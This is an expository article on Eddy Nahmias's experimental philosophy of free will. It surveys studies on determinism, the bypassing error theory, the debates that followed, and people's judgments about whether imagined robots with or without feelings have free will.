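# Eddy Nahmias on free will and attributed consciousness: surveys, bypassing and robots

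## Free will, determinism and the first surveys of ordinary opinion (2005–2007)

Eddy Nahmias is a philosopher at Georgia State University who studies free will partly by argument and partly by asking people with no training in philosophy what they think about it. He holds that free will can exist even if the past and the laws of nature settle everything that happens. He also makes a separate psychological claim, that most people don't see a conflict between the two. In *Intuitions about Free Will, Determinism, and Bypassing*, a later chapter, he writes that most people have to be persuaded that there is one. On his account, people are troubled instead by the thought that their own wishes and plans make no difference to what they do and, in his more recent work, by the thought of an agent that feels nothing.

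Free will here means the control over one's choices and actions that people usually think necessary for deserving praise or blame. A driver who decides to run a red light exercises this control, unlike one whose foot jerks onto the pedal during a seizure. Nahmias (2012), in *Free will and responsibility*, describes free will as a set of capacities for conscious choice and control of action. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, including a diner's choice between soup and salad as well as the timing of eclipses. Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true. On this view, a diner who picks soup because she wants it chooses freely, even if a long chain of causes led her to want it. Incompatibilists hold that she did not choose freely if events before her birth already fixed her choice. Some incompatibilists,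 called libertarians (the word has nothing to do with politics here), believe that people have free will and conclude that determinism is false. Others, called sceptics, conclude that nobody has free will.

"Conscious" also has two senses. Phenomenal consciousness is felt experience, such as the ache of a bad tooth. Access consciousness is the availability of information for reasoning, speech and controlling action, whether or not anything is felt. For example, a motorist who notices the fuel light can mention it, work out how far the tank will last and turn off at the next station. The first surveys were about humans, who have both kinds of consciousness, so the difference caused no difficulty until Nahmias began asking about robots.

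### Why philosophers care what other people think

Both sides of the debate claim that common sense supports them, because the side it supports can ask the other for an argument. Robert Kane, a libertarian, wrote that ordinary people "start out as natural incompatibilists" and give up this view only because of clever philosophical arguments. Laura Ekstrom, Galen Strawson and Thomas Pink have said much the same. William Lycan, however, calls compatibilism the default position, and Susan Wolf recommends her own version of it as the one that fits all our intuitions about responsibility.

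Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2006), in *Is Incompatibilism Intuitive?*, argued that incompatibilists need support from ordinary intuitions more than their opponents do. Incompatibilists say that free will and determinism cannot coexist, and anyone who says this of two things must give a reason when neither plainly excludes the other. Free will as they understand it also requires more to be true of the world, either a gap in the causal chain at the right place inside the agent or a special kind of causation that only agents have. Nahmias and colleagues compare two philosophers who agree that beliefs and desires cause actions, one of whom adds that the beliefs and desires must not be physical. That philosopher has to justify the added requirement. If ordinary thinking about free will already included such a requirement, that would be justification enough, but if it does not, it is hard to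 see why anyone should revise the concept to make it more demanding. Majority opinion cannot settle whether compatibilism is true, and Nahmias and colleagues do not claim that it can. They say that a theory at odds with widely shared judgments is at a disadvantage and needs other strengths to compensate.

### Jeremy, Jill, Fred and Barney

In *Surveying Freedom* (2005), Nahmias, Stephen Morris, Thomas Nadelhoffer and Jason Turner reported the first two surveys, about Jeremy and about the twins Fred and Barney; the results for Jill followed in the 2006 paper. Two of the four were compatibilists and two were incompatibilists. They turned Kane's remark into a prediction that most people who read about an agent in a deterministic world will deny that he acts of his own free will and is morally responsible. They kept the word "determinism" out of the stories because students in early trials often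 took it to mean the lack of free will, so using it would have presupposed the answer.

In the first story, a supercomputer of the next century can deduce the future from the laws of nature and the complete state of the world. Twenty years before Jeremy Hall is born, it predicts that he will rob Fidelity Bank at 6:00 pm on January 26, 2195, and he does. Other groups read that Jeremy saves a child or goes jogging. In another story, the universe restarts repeatedly from the same conditions under the same laws, and Jill decides to steal a necklace every time. In a third, genes and environment completely cause everyone's beliefs and values. A selfish family adopts Fred, and a kind one adopts his identical twin, Barney. Each later finds a wallet holding $1,000, and after deliberating, Fred keeps his and Barney returns his.

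| Story | Acted of own free will | Morally responsible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jeremy robs a bank | 76% (16 of 21) | 83% (15 of 18) |
| Jeremy saves a child | 68% (15 of 22) | 88% (16 of 18) |
| Jeremy goes jogging | 79% (15 of 19) | not asked |
| Jill steals a necklace | 66% | 77% |
| Fred keeps the wallet | 76% (26 of 34) | 60% (21 of 35) |
| Barney returns the wallet | 76% (26 of 34) | 64% (23 of 36) |

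The prediction failed in every row. Each person in the Jeremy study answered only one question about him, so the match between answers about freedom and responsibility does not come from people trying to be consistent. Answers about whether Jeremy could have chosen otherwise varied more. Of those asked, 67% said he could have chosen not to rob the bank, but only 38% said he could have chosen not to save the child and 43% that he could have chosen not to go jogging. Some people seem to call an act free even when they believe the agent had no alternative.

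The groups were very small. With 16 of 21 people answering yes, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 89%, and the result for saving the child was not statistically significant. All participants were Florida State University students who had taken no college philosophy. Most readers of the Jeremy story thought it impossible, and the team excluded those who failed a comprehension check on its deterministic setting. Still, 70 to 85% gave the same sort of answer in almost every pilot survey, and the trend held even when the story stated that it was physically impossible for Jeremy to do anything else. Nahmias and colleagues concluded only that most people do not express incompatibilist intuitions in these cases, and they noted a steady minority who do.

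An incompatibilist can answer that people see the conflict only once they understand what determinism implies. Nahmias and colleagues replied that explaining the implications usually means giving the incompatibilist's argument, whose premises are disputed. In that case, philosophers are talking people into incompatibilism. This is a fair reply to Kane, but it doesn't affect an incompatibilist who never relied on people's first reactions.

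### Universe A and Universe B

Nichols and Knobe (2007) posed a stronger challenge. In *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, they gave undergraduates at the University of Utah a description of two universes. In Universe A, past events completely cause everything that happens, including John's decision to have French fries at lunch. Given the past, that decision "had to happen". Universe B works the same way except for human decisions. The past does not completely cause Mary's lunch order, and she could have chosen something different. More than 90% of the students thought Universe B was more like ours.

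One group then answered an abstract question about whether a person in Universe A can be fully morally responsible for their actions, and 86% said no. Another group read about Bill, who lives in Universe A and burns down his house with his wife and three children inside so that he can be with his secretary. In this group, 72% said Bill is fully morally responsible. With a shorter description of the crime, the figure fell to 50%, still far above the share who answered yes to the abstract question.

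Nichols and Knobe proposed that most people hold an incompatibilist theory of responsibility, which abstract questions bring out, and that a vivid crime provokes an emotion that stops them applying it. They call this a performance error. To check that concreteness alone did not explain the difference, they compared two concrete cases: Bill, who stalks and rapes a stranger, and Mark, who cheats on his taxes. In Universe A, 64% said that Bill could be fully responsible and 23% said so of Mark. In Universe B the figures were 95% and 89%. Nichols and Knobe noted that a faulty process can still produce a correct answer, and they regarded the choice between this model and its rivals as open.

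Scott Kimbrough, a philosopher at Jacksonville University, objects that strong emotion is not in itself a sign of error. Weeping over a poem doesn't mean a reader is wrong to find it moving, though being the poet's best friend could distort the reader's judgment. Friendship is irrelevant to judging a poem, but anger at a rapist is a normal part of blaming him. Nor did anyone measure how angry the students were about the hypothetical rape. Kimbrough also offers another explanation for why they judged Bill, the rapist, differently from Mark, the tax cheat. Excuses lose their force as the offence gets worse. J. L. Austin remarked that "inadvertently" is an acceptable excuse for treading on a snail but not for treading on a baby. Similarly, "it had to happen" may excuse a tax cheat but not a rapist, in which case the students made no mistake in judging the two men differently.

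Nichols and Knobe can reply that they already accept that emotion plays a role in normal moral judgment, and that determinism, if it excuses anyone, should excuse everyone equally. The second point does not settle the dispute, which is about how people actually use excuses rather than how they should. The Universe B figures do not settle it either, because Kimbrough's account also predicts that people will see both men as responsible there, where neither has an excuse. Kimbrough acknowledged that his own claim about excuses was untested.

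Later evidence casts more doubt on the emotion account than on the abstract result. Cova and Kitano (2014), in *Experimental Philosophy and the Compatibility of Free Will and Determinism*, report that the answers to the abstract question were replicated among students in the United States, India, Hong Kong and Colombia. The one published direct attempt to reproduce the difference between high and low emotion failed twice. Twelve patients with a form of dementia that blunts emotion also gave mostly compatibilist answers about Bill and Jeremy, although the performance-error view predicts that they would lean towards incompatibilism. There is also no obvious outrage to explain why 79% thought that Jeremy went jogging freely. *Forget the Folk* (Clark, Winegard and Baumeister, 2019) presents a related argument about motives rather than passing emotions, that people call free will compatible with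 determinism when they want to uphold moral responsibility.

### Trouble with the descriptions

Nahmias made a different complaint after reading Nichols and Knobe's work before its publication. In *Folk Fears about Freedom and Responsibility* (2006), he argued that their wording could lead readers into a logical mistake. Determinism is the claim that □((P₀ ∧ L) → P), where P₀ is the actual past, L is the laws of nature, P is the present state of the world and □ means "necessarily". In other words, given that past and those laws, the present must be as it is. It does not follow that □P, that the present had to be this way whatever came before, because the past could have been different. A student who reads that decisions in Universe B do "not have to happen" the way they do may conclude that decisions in Universe A have to happen as they do whatever came before, which is fatalism.

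Nichols and Knobe have a partial answer, since both groups read the same description and a bias in it cannot by itself explain why their answers differ. Nahmias suggested that the answers differ because the abstract question leads people to compare Universe A with Universe B, while the question about Bill leads them to compare him with other people in Universe A, who are no freer than he is.

He also doubted that people draw the line where Universe B has it, between human decisions and everything else. He asked 99 students whether, if the universe started over from identical conditions, a lightning bolt would hit the same tree, a woman would again order vanilla ice cream, and another would again steal a necklace. Those answering no numbered 49, 52 and 55. Only nine thought that the lightning would repeat and the human choices would not. (The question mentioned "everything" happening the same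 way, so a few may have had human choices in mind even in the lightning case, as he conceded.)

Lim and Chen (2018), in *Is compatibilism intuitive?*, make the complaint about wording against Nahmias himself, arguing that his several formulations of determinism are not conceptually equivalent, so data from one cannot simply be added to data from another. The stories do differ, since Jeremy's relies on perfect prediction, Jill's on the same beginning always having the same outcome, and the twins' on where beliefs and values come from. Lim and Chen added short interviews to the usual questionnaires, which led them to make a small change to the survey. They hold that the amended version better reveals what people think, and they use it to argue against the claim that ordinary intuition is generally compatibilist.

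The best defence of Nahmias's results is that three different stories produced similar answers, which makes it less likely that a quirk in one story explains them. Nichols and Knobe themselves gave weight to this point. But the defence works only if each story conveys determinism. *Natural Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Intrusive Metaphysics* (2020) re-examines two of the classic studies and traces much of the apparent compatibilism to people who read indeterminism into the deterministic stories. This is a more serious problem for the early figures than their small samples.

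### Brain chemistry against thoughts and plans

To test how much the description of determinism matters, Nahmias held determinism fixed and varied the kind of causes described. Participants read about an imaginary planet, Erta, whose inhabitants look, talk and behave much as humans do. Half read that Ertan neuroscientists have discovered that chemical reactions and neural processes completely cause every decision, and that earlier events involving genes and physical environment completely cause those processes. The other half read that Ertan psychologists have discovered that thoughts, desires and plans completely cause every decision, and that earlier events involving genes and upbringing completely cause those mental states. Nahmias then asked all participants whether Ertans can act of their own free will and whether they deserve credit or blame.

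The answers came from 49 Georgia State students who had taken no college philosophy and had passed the comprehension checks. When the story gave brain chemistry as the cause, 18% (4 of 22) said that Ertans act of their own free will and 19% (4 of 21) that they deserve credit or blame. When it gave thoughts and plans as the cause, the figures were 72% (18 of 25) and 77% (17 of 22). About a third of those who read the brain-chemistry story failed the checks, and three-quarters of them had called the Ertans free. Including them would raise the 18% to about 36%, still half the figure for the other story. Nahmias repeated the study in 2007 with Justin Coates and Trevor Kvaran, and Cova and Kitano report that the result held among 1,124 undergraduates.

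Both stories are equally deterministic, so determinism alone cannot explain the difference. Nahmias proposed that the brain story suggests bypassing, in which an agent does what she does regardless of what she thinks, wants or tries to do. He acknowledged that a libertarian could interpret the figures differently. On this view, the description of brain chemistry may make readers fully aware of determinism for the first time, while the description of thoughts and plans lets them forget it and assume that Ertans choose their thoughts freely.

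Felipe De Brigard and colleagues raised a different difficulty in 2009. They told 60 students about Dennis, who punches a jogger and then learns that he has an illness causing uncontrollable aggression. The mean responsibility rating was 3.8 on a seven-point scale whether the illness was called "psychological" or "neurological". Cova and Kitano answer that readers probably see such an illness as foreign to what Dennis really wants under either label. His story therefore doesn't describe a person acting on his own desires and plans, as the Ertan psychologists' findings did.

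## The bypassing account of why determinism seems to threaten free will (2010–2025)

The Ertan experiment gave some evidence that people worry about bypassing, but Nahmias had not asked the participants whether they thought an Ertan's wishes made any difference. He and Dylan Murray first asked people about this directly in a 2010 paper. In *Explaining Away Incompatibilist Intuitions*, Murray and Nahmias (2012) argued that most people who seem to be incompatibilists have misread determinism as bypassing.

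Determinism does not imply bypassing, which means acting regardless of one's own thoughts and wishes. In *Your Brain as the Source of Free Will Worth Wanting*, Nahmias describes a person who chooses between two job offers, A and B, and takes B because she wants a challenging job. Suppose that the past and the laws of nature fixed this choice before she was born. They did so through her wish for a challenge. If she had cared most about staying close to home, and A had been closer, she would have taken A. Something earlier would have had to be different for her to want that, but determinism only concerns what follows from the actual past. By contrast, a person acting on a hypnotist's command to take B would take it whatever she wanted.

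Compatibilists and incompatibilists agree that bypassing would destroy free will and that determinism does not imply it. Murray and Nahmias use this shared ground to build an error theory, an explanation of an intuition that also shows it to rest on a mistake:

1. Many people who read about a deterministic universe say that nobody in it has free will or is morally responsible.
2. Most of these people also think that what anyone in that universe believes, wants or decides has no effect on what they do.
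3. They deny free will because they think this.
4. Determinism does not imply that beliefs, wants and decisions have no effect.
5. Therefore, their answers rest on a mistake about determinism and do not show that they see determinism itself as a threat to free will.

The conclusion is about what people think free will requires. If it is right, incompatibilists lose the support of common sense, but their philosophical arguments could still succeed. Free will could also still be under threat. Nahmias writes in *Intuitions about Free Will, Determinism, and Bypassing* that psychology and neuroscience could show that bypassing really happens, and that this is the threat ordinary people recognise.

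### Measuring bypassing

Murray and Nahmias divided their participants into four groups. Two read Nichols and Knobe's description of Universe A, followed by either the abstract question or the story of Bill, who kills his family. The other two read about the restarting universe, described either in general terms or through Jill's theft of a necklace. Everyone rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Three statements, about free will, moral responsibility and deserving blame, made up a free will score. Four others made up a bypassing score: that people's decisions have no effect on what they are finally caused to do, that their wants have no effect on it, that their beliefs have no effect on it, and that people have no control over their actions. Participants also rated the statement that everything has to happen as it does even if the past had been different.

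Björnsson's *Incompatibilism and “Bypassed” Agency* gives the correlation between bypassing scores and free will scores as −0.73 in a sample of about 250, so the people who agreed most with the bypassing statements were usually those who denied free will. Murray and Nahmias also ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect on another occurs through a third. The two groups that read abstract descriptions differed in their free will scores, but which description people had read no longer predicted those scores once the analysis took bypassing scores into account.

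In a second study, Murray and Nahmias added a passage to the stories explaining that people's beliefs, desires and decisions are part of the causal chains that lead to their actions. As they had predicted, free will scores rose and bypassing scores fell. But the drop in bypassing was modest. Among readers of the Universe A description, the share giving bypassing answers fell from 66% to 49%. They suggest that this description invites a bypassing reading so strongly that the extra passage seemed to contradict it, leaving readers unsure what to think.

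### What "no effect" can mean

Björnsson and Pereboom (2014), in *Free Will Skepticism and Bypassing*, doubt that the participants meant what Murray and Nahmias took them to mean. A participant who says that wants have "no effect" may mean that the action would have happened whatever the agent wanted, which is a mistake about determinism. But she may mean that wants are not an ultimate source of action, because earlier events determined what the agent would want. In a deterministic universe, this is true. They compare wants to the strings of a marionette. The strings control the puppet in the sense that it moves when they do, but in another sense they control nothing, because the puppeteer determines all their movements.

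Incompatibilists rely on the more demanding sense in the Consequence Argument, which Peter van Inwagen defended in 1983. Let N(X) mean that nobody has a choice about X. Nobody has a choice about the distant past (P₀) or the laws of nature (L), so N(P₀ ∧ L). If determinism is true, then □((P₀ ∧ L) → A) for any action A that someone performs. Van Inwagen concludes that nobody has a choice about that action either, or N(A). Compatibilists dispute what it means to have a choice, but a person who finds the argument convincing hasn't misunderstood determinism.

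To find out which sense people had in mind, Björnsson and Pereboom asked 69 participants to rate the statement that earlier events cause an agent's action by affecting what she believes and wants, which in turn causes her to act (the "throughpass" statement). Anyone who believed in bypassing should reject this. The average rating was 4.17 out of 6, and only ten participants disagreed or strongly disagreed. Throughpass ratings had a correlation of just 0.12 with free will scores, although bypassing scores were again strongly related to free will scores.

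Björnsson repeated the test with 155 people. He dropped the statement about control, which he thought too close to free will itself, and replaced "what they end up being caused to do" with "what they do". Bypassing and free will scores still correlated at −0.63. But 122 of the 155 agreed with throughpass to some degree, and people who agreed with it were slightly more likely to agree with the bypassing statements too (a correlation of 0.25), when they should have been much less likely to. In two further studies, with 109 and 136 people, he found no significant correlation between throughpass and bypassing. For the second, he reworded the throughpass statement to make clear that the agent's decision determines how she acts.

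The small positive correlation could arise because some people agree with most survey statements. But this tendency does not explain the responses of people who gave the lowest ratings to free will and responsibility. They were willing to disagree with a statement, yet most of them gave throughpass the highest ratings.

Björnsson's own explanation comes from earlier work with Karl Persson. They argue that people hold an agent responsible when they see her motives as a significant part of the explanation of what happened, and that which explanation people pick depends on their interests. Most people would say a house burned down because lightning struck it, whereas a fire engineer might blame the missing lightning rod. A story that starts at the beginning of the universe makes an agent's motives look like links in a causal chain. Readers who adopt this perspective will deny that she is responsible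 and also agree that her wants have no effect, meaning no independent effect. Björnsson still thinks incompatibilism is probably a mistake, though a subtler one than confusing determinism with bypassing.

In *Intuitions about Free Will and the Failure to Comprehend Determinism*, Nadelhoffer, Samuel Murray and Dykhuis tried to remove the ambiguity with new wording. One of their statements was that John would have chosen the French fries whatever his wants and beliefs had been, which is hard to read as a claim about ultimate sources. Two others, that it is "not up to John" and that it makes no sense to say he made his own choice, are easily read that way. In *Do People Understand Determinism?*, Murray, Dykhuis and Nadelhoffer defend these two on the grounds that answers to them closely match answers to the statement that wants and beliefs have no effect. But Björnsson and Pereboom dispute what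 "no effect" means, so the match cannot settle how people read the two statements.

### Which judgment comes first

Even if people do mean bypassing, that may not be why they deny free will. In *The Lesson of Bypassing*, Rose and Nichols argue that people first conclude that determinism rules out free will and then agree with the bypassing statements as a result. A mediation analysis cannot rule this out, because it assumes a causal direction. Murray and Nahmias told Rose and Nichols that they had since run their own analysis in the opposite direction and that it worked that way too.

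Rose and Nichols therefore compared complete causal models. They asked 60 people about either the deterministic Universe A or the indeterministic Universe B. D is the universe a person was asked about, B is their bypassing score and F is their free will score. If bypassing comes first (D → B → F), knowing D should not help predict F once we know B. If the denial of free will comes first (D → F → B), knowing D should not help predict B once we know F. The data were consistent with the second model (p = 0.34, where a high value means a good fit) and conflicted with the first (p = 0.001). Björnsson found the same pattern among his 109 participants, with p = 0.82 for the second model and p < 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ for the first.

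The reversed order would also explain why people apply bypassing selectively. In earlier studies, people did not say that a volcano would erupt regardless of the physical processes before it, or that a computer's programs and data have no effect on what it does. Rose and Nichols gave 95 people one of three deterministic stories and asked whether the relevant cause had any effect and whether the event happened at all in that universe.

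| Event in a deterministic universe | Average agreement that the cause has no effect (1 to 7) | Said that such events happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People make decisions | 4.75 | 53% |
| People add numbers | 3.50 | 88% |
| Trees fall over in an earthquake | 2.00 | 100% |

Nearly half denied that anyone in such a universe makes decisions. Rose and Nichols conclude that people think decisions are by nature undetermined, and that those who say decisions have "no effect" mean that there are no decisions. In the same way, a determinist can agree that random processes have no effect on behaviour because she thinks there are none. Björnsson accepts that bypassing judgments do not come first but rejects this explanation. He asked participants whether people in Universe A believe things and make decisions based on those beliefs, and models in which the answers caused the bypassing scores did not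 fit his data.

Nahmias has two defences here. First, the models assume that no unmeasured factor influences both scores, and Rose and Nichols concede that they cannot exclude models nobody has specified yet. Björnsson's shift of perspective would be one such factor, although it would not support the error theory. The second and stronger defence is an experiment in which Murray and Nahmias told readers that mental states do affect actions, and free will scores went up. This is some evidence that beliefs about bypassing influence judgments about free will, but the added passage also drew attention to the agent's motives, which on Björnsson's account would raise the scores anyway.

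Better evidence that people care about bypassing comes from stories that make it explicit. Andow and Cova (2015), in *Why compatibilist intuitions are not mistaken*, used a story about a magic book that forces John to kill his wife, which deep down he does not want to do. Only 5 of 86 participants said both that the book bypassed John's mental states and that he acted freely and responsibly. In a milder version, where the book made the killing inevitable but John still killed "so that he can marry his lover", more people called him free, mostly those who saw no bypassing. Andow and Cova infer that people require an agent to be the source of her action but not to have been able to do otherwise. But the first story also describes compulsion, which could explain some of the effect. People may also reject free will under bypassing but reject it under determinism for a different reason.

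### Whether people understand determinism at all

Nadelhoffer and colleagues tested for two misreadings besides bypassing. One is fatalism, the idea that an event will happen no matter what came before. The other, which they call intrusion, is reading indeterminism into a deterministic story, for example by thinking that John could have skipped the fries even if everything before his decision had been exactly the same. Each participant answered questions about only one misreading. Of 585 people in two studies, 81% agreed with at least one mistaken statement. When the researchers counted only people whose average answer was on the mistaken side, the figure was 70%.

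Some of the detailed results are a problem for Nahmias's account. In the Universe A study, 95 of the 97 people who answered the bypassing questions agreed with at least one of the statements, yet half of all participants said that a person in Universe A could have free will. The correlation between bypassing and free will ratings was −0.16, too weak to distinguish from zero, perhaps partly because nearly everyone agreed with the bypassing statements, which left little variation. In the story of Jeremy the bank robber, where the average bypassing answer was near the middle of the scale, the correlation was −0.53. Intrusion correlated more strongly with free will ratings in both studies, at 0.81 and 0.61. Many people who call an agent in a deterministic story free are apparently imagining a universe that isn't deterministic.

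Murray and colleagues then gave 556 people one of seven standard stories and tested each person for all three errors. Only 16 made none, and 190 made all three. Among people who did not read indeterminism into the story, those who also avoided the bypassing error gave free will an average rating of 4.16 out of 7, compared with 2.69 for those who made it. The bypassing account predicts this difference. But 4.16 is barely above the midpoint, even though Murray and Nahmias had claimed that the vast majority of people who understand determinism find it compatible with free will. The same group rated moral responsibility higher, at 5.39. Murray and colleagues conclude that most people have no grasp of the concept of determinism, so their answers to such stories cannot support either side.

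Knobe (2025), in *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, takes the strange answers at face value. If some participants in a survey on abortion said that it sends the soul of the fetus to hell, researchers might think this badly wrong, but they would have learned what those participants believe and should not keep rewriting the questions to get rid of the answer. Knobe argues that people likewise really do think that a person in a deterministic universe would act as she does even if her beliefs and values were different, although a computer's output there would still depend on its data and code. They also think that a person there could give in to a craving for ice cream but could not resist one. Knobe concludes that people hold an extreme form of incompatibilism, on which determinism would disrupt ordinary human agency but leave computers working normally.

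Samuel Murray replied that participants contradict themselves. A fair number agree both that a person will do something no matter what and that there was a slight chance he could have chosen not to. Murray took this to suggest that they don't know what they are talking about. Knobe answered that people have conflicting intuitions, as philosophers do, and that most aren't puzzled enough to spend years resolving them. Murray granted that inconsistent answers alone do not prove that people lack a concept, and Knobe said he was open to either interpretation.

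Nahmias could accept much of what Knobe says. Even if people sincerely believe that what they want makes no difference under determinism, that belief is false, and a denial of free will that depends on it gives incompatibilists no support. But he cannot accept Rose and Nichols's proposal that people reject free will first and the false belief follows.

### The source of a decision

Nahmias thinks people's views on free will are hard to determine because people are "theory-lite", meaning that they are confident that humans can make choices and control their actions but have few fixed beliefs about what makes this possible. In a 2014 study, he, Jason Shepard and Shane Reuter described to college students a future in which Jill wears a brain scanner for a month and neuroscientists predict all her decisions before she is aware of them. Of the students, 80% thought such technology possible, and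 between 75% and 90%, depending on the question, gave answers implying that such prediction was compatible with free will and responsibility. The minority who saw a threat also tended to say that people's reasons would have no effect on what they do. Nahmias acknowledges a rival explanation, that participants ignored the perfect predictions once they began thinking about a person making decisions.

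Nahmias also responds to the philosophical worry behind "no effect", that nobody can be the source of a decision the distant past already settled. He draws on the interventionist theory of causation, on which one thing causes another if changing the first, while holding other influences fixed, would change the second. He identifies the source of an outcome as the cause with the strongest and most stable connection to it. The person who chose job B would have chosen differently with a different goal, and with the same goal she would have chosen B across a wide range of circumstances, such as different salaries. On his view the source of the decision is her own deliberation, because no single event from before her birth is as closely connected to her choice, even if all those events together were enough to bring it about.

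Nahmias applies the same idea to the manipulation argument, which Pereboom and others have used against compatibilism. If a neuroscientist secretly arranges a person's brain so that he will decide to do something, he does not seem responsible, and incompatibilists say that determinism puts everyone in the same position. Nahmias replies that the manipulator's intention is the source of the decision, because she would adjust her methods to get the result she wants, whereas the distant past involves no such intention. An incompatibilist can respond by replacing the neuroscientist with a freak accident that leaves the brain in the same state. Since no outside intention is then the source, Nahmias must either find another difference or accept that the victim of the accident decides freely. His account also does not make anyone an ultimate source in Björnsson and Pereboom's sense. Nahmias grants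 this, and says that the idea of being an uncaused cause is probably unintelligible.

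## Experiments with imagined robots (2015–2019)

The bypassing account concerns whether an agent's thoughts and wishes affect what she does, and leaves open whether she must also feel anything. Stories about humans are a poor way to test this, because readers assume that humans are conscious and may keep assuming it when told otherwise. Shepherd (2014), in *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility*, ran into this problem in an experiment with 166 people. Of these, 99 read about Jim, who has no conscious awareness of anything on his right side, although his brain still processes what is there. Jim punches Larry, who is standing on that side. Forty of the 99 said that Jim was aware he was punching Larry, and they rated his free will higher than the other 59 did (4.68 against 3.85 on a six-point scale).

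Readers do not make the same assumption about a robot, so an experimenter can describe one that behaves exactly like a human and change only whether it has feelings. This also helps to separate two reasons why consciousness might matter. It might matter only because it helps people deliberate, in which case a robot that deliberated equally well without feeling anything should seem just as free. If such a robot seems less free, people probably regard feeling as important in itself.

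### Sal and the wallet

In another experiment, Shepherd asked 179 adults to imagine future machines that have computers for brains but look, talk and act just like humans. One group read that the machines actually feel pain, experience emotions, see colours and consciously deliberate about what to do. Another group read that they do none of these things, even when they say "Ouch!" Participants then read about a machine called Sal, which notices that a man has left his wallet on a coffee-shop table and either returns it or steals it.

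Participants rated statements from 1 to 6, with higher numbers meaning more agreement. (Shepherd's printed labels for this experiment reverse the scale, but his conclusions fit only this order.) The average rating for whether Sal acted of his own free will was 4.98 when he was conscious and 2.97 when he was not. Whether he stole the wallet or returned it made no difference. Ratings of moral responsibility, control, blame or praise, and whether Sal decided to act followed the same pattern. Of 94 participants, 68 agreed that it makes sense to suppose that the nonconscious Sal behaves just like a human without being conscious.

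The two versions of Sal differed in more than feeling, however. People who read that Sal does not consciously deliberate may have concluded that he does not deliberate at all, which would fit their low ratings of whether he decided to act. Shepherd suggested that people may struggle to imagine nonconscious deliberation. If so, Sal may have seemed unfree because he seemed unable to make decisions.

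### Why feeling might matter

Shepherd left philosophers with the task of explaining the link between consciousness and free will. Nahmias, Allen and Loveall, in *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, a chapter in Feltz, Missal and Sims's *Free Will, Causality, and Neuroscience* (2020), proposed an explanation based on caring:

1. An agent has free will only if things can matter to it.
2. Things can matter to an agent only if it can care about them, and so about how its choices turn out.
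3. An agent can care about something only if it can feel emotions such as joy when that thing does well and disappointment when it does badly.
4. Feeling an emotion requires phenomenal consciousness.
5. Therefore, an agent without phenomenal consciousness has no free will, however intelligently it behaves.

The proposal combines ideas from three philosophers. P. F. Strawson argued in 1962 that people are responsible when it is appropriate for others to feel emotions such as resentment or gratitude toward them, or for them to feel guilt. Nahmias and his co-authors take this to suggest that people see only agents who can feel such emotions as responsible. They therefore add that an agent making moral decisions about other people must be capable of these emotions as well as simple joy or disappointment. They also adopt Harry Frankfurt's idea that a free agent guides his conduct by what he really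 cares about. On Chandra Sripada's account of caring, someone who cares about a thing wants it for its own sake, wants to go on caring about it, and has emotions that depend on how it fares. Sripada's example is Paul, who cares about children in Sudan and is liable to sadness and despair when things go badly for them.

The third step is the easiest to dispute. Sripada defines caring by the role it plays in a person's psychology, and he does not explicitly say that this role requires felt experience. A robot could pursue a goal for its own sake, resist attempts to change the goal and rearrange all its other plans to protect it. Daniel Dennett suggested in 1984 that nonconscious creatures could evaluate themselves rationally and respond to reasons, and asked whether freedom depends on anything more. Nahmias and colleagues answer that such a robot might represent and evaluate its motives but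 would lack the satisfaction and suffering that caring seems to consist of. In a draft of the chapter, they called it "implausible" that anything could really matter to an agent that feels nothing. In the published version, they called it "inconceivable". The stronger claim still rests on their own intuition, and a survey showing that other people share that intuition would not show that it is correct.

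The proposal also goes beyond Nahmias's earlier description of free will. In *Free Will as a Psychological Accomplishment*, he listed abilities that people have to different degrees, including imagining options, evaluating them in light of one's desires and cares, choosing, and using willpower to carry out the choice. He left it to science to find out how well these processes work without conscious awareness. If the caring proposal is right, a robot could imagine, compare and choose as well as any human and still not be free.

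### Robots against humans

In their first study, Nahmias and colleagues analysed answers from 324 undergraduates at Georgia State University, after excluding 49 who had left questions unanswered, failed attention checks or rushed. One group read about humanoid robots that learn from experience, another about robots whose makers had programmed them with everything they would need, and a third about humans. All three groups then read about the same behaviour. Taylor yells and guards a hand after someone slams it in a car door, Sam spills water on Gillian and apologises profusely, Kelly frees a dog's paw from a sewer grate, Frances shivers on a snowy walk and puts on gloves, and Ryan hesitates between two cereals before choosing Corn Flakes.

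The students rated statements from 1 to 7, and the researchers combined the ratings into seven scales. The free will scale included statements that the robots can make choices, have the ability to do otherwise and control their actions. The other six covered moral responsibility, basic emotions such as fear and sadness, Strawsonian emotions, conscious sensations such as the smell of food, reasoning, and understanding other minds. Robots scored lower than humans on every scale, although they had done the same things. The robots' average ratings were near the midpoint, so students seemed unsure whether robots had minds rather than convinced that they didn't.

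Learning made no detectable difference. Nahmias and colleagues had not expected this, and suggest that people may think of all robots as fully programmed, regardless of what they read in a short description. If so, the result provides little evidence about whether learning matters to free will.

The researchers also asked whether the robots have conscious experiences. Students who answered yes gave the robots higher ratings on all seven scales than those who answered no. But the students' own answers determined which group they were in. Someone who tends to see robots as humanlike would probably credit them with consciousness, guilt and free will, even if none of these judgments led to the others. In the second study, the researchers therefore assigned the descriptions at random.

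### Robots with and without feelings

Nahmias and colleagues recruited 474 more Georgia State students and analysed 278. (They report removing 198, which would leave 276.) The 198 include everyone who read a third description that the researchers left out of the analysis, so most of those removed were probably not careless. In one of the two remaining versions, the robots "actually feel pain, see colors, and experience emotions". In the other, they process information and behave in the same ways but only appear to feel and see. Neither version mentioned conscious deliberation, which removed the main difficulty with Shepherd's story.

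The table compares the groups in both studies. The statistic t measures the gap between two groups relative to the spread of their answers. With samples of this size, a value of about 2 or more is statistically significant. For the second study, t is the square root of the F value in the chapter.

| Scale | Humans vs robots (Study 1) | Students who said robots are conscious vs not (Study 1) | Robots with vs without feelings (Study 2) |
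| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free will | 12.62 | 5.97 | 1.97 |
| Moral responsibility | 10.72 | 4.72 | 0.89 |
| Basic emotions | 20.00 | 7.09 | 3.71 |
| Strawsonian emotions | 17.21 | 8.57 | 2.62 |
| Conscious sensations | 14.73 | 7.11 | 4.69 |
| Reasoning and reflection | 14.94 | 7.70 | 0.74 |
| Understanding other minds | 10.28 | 8.01 | 1.54 |

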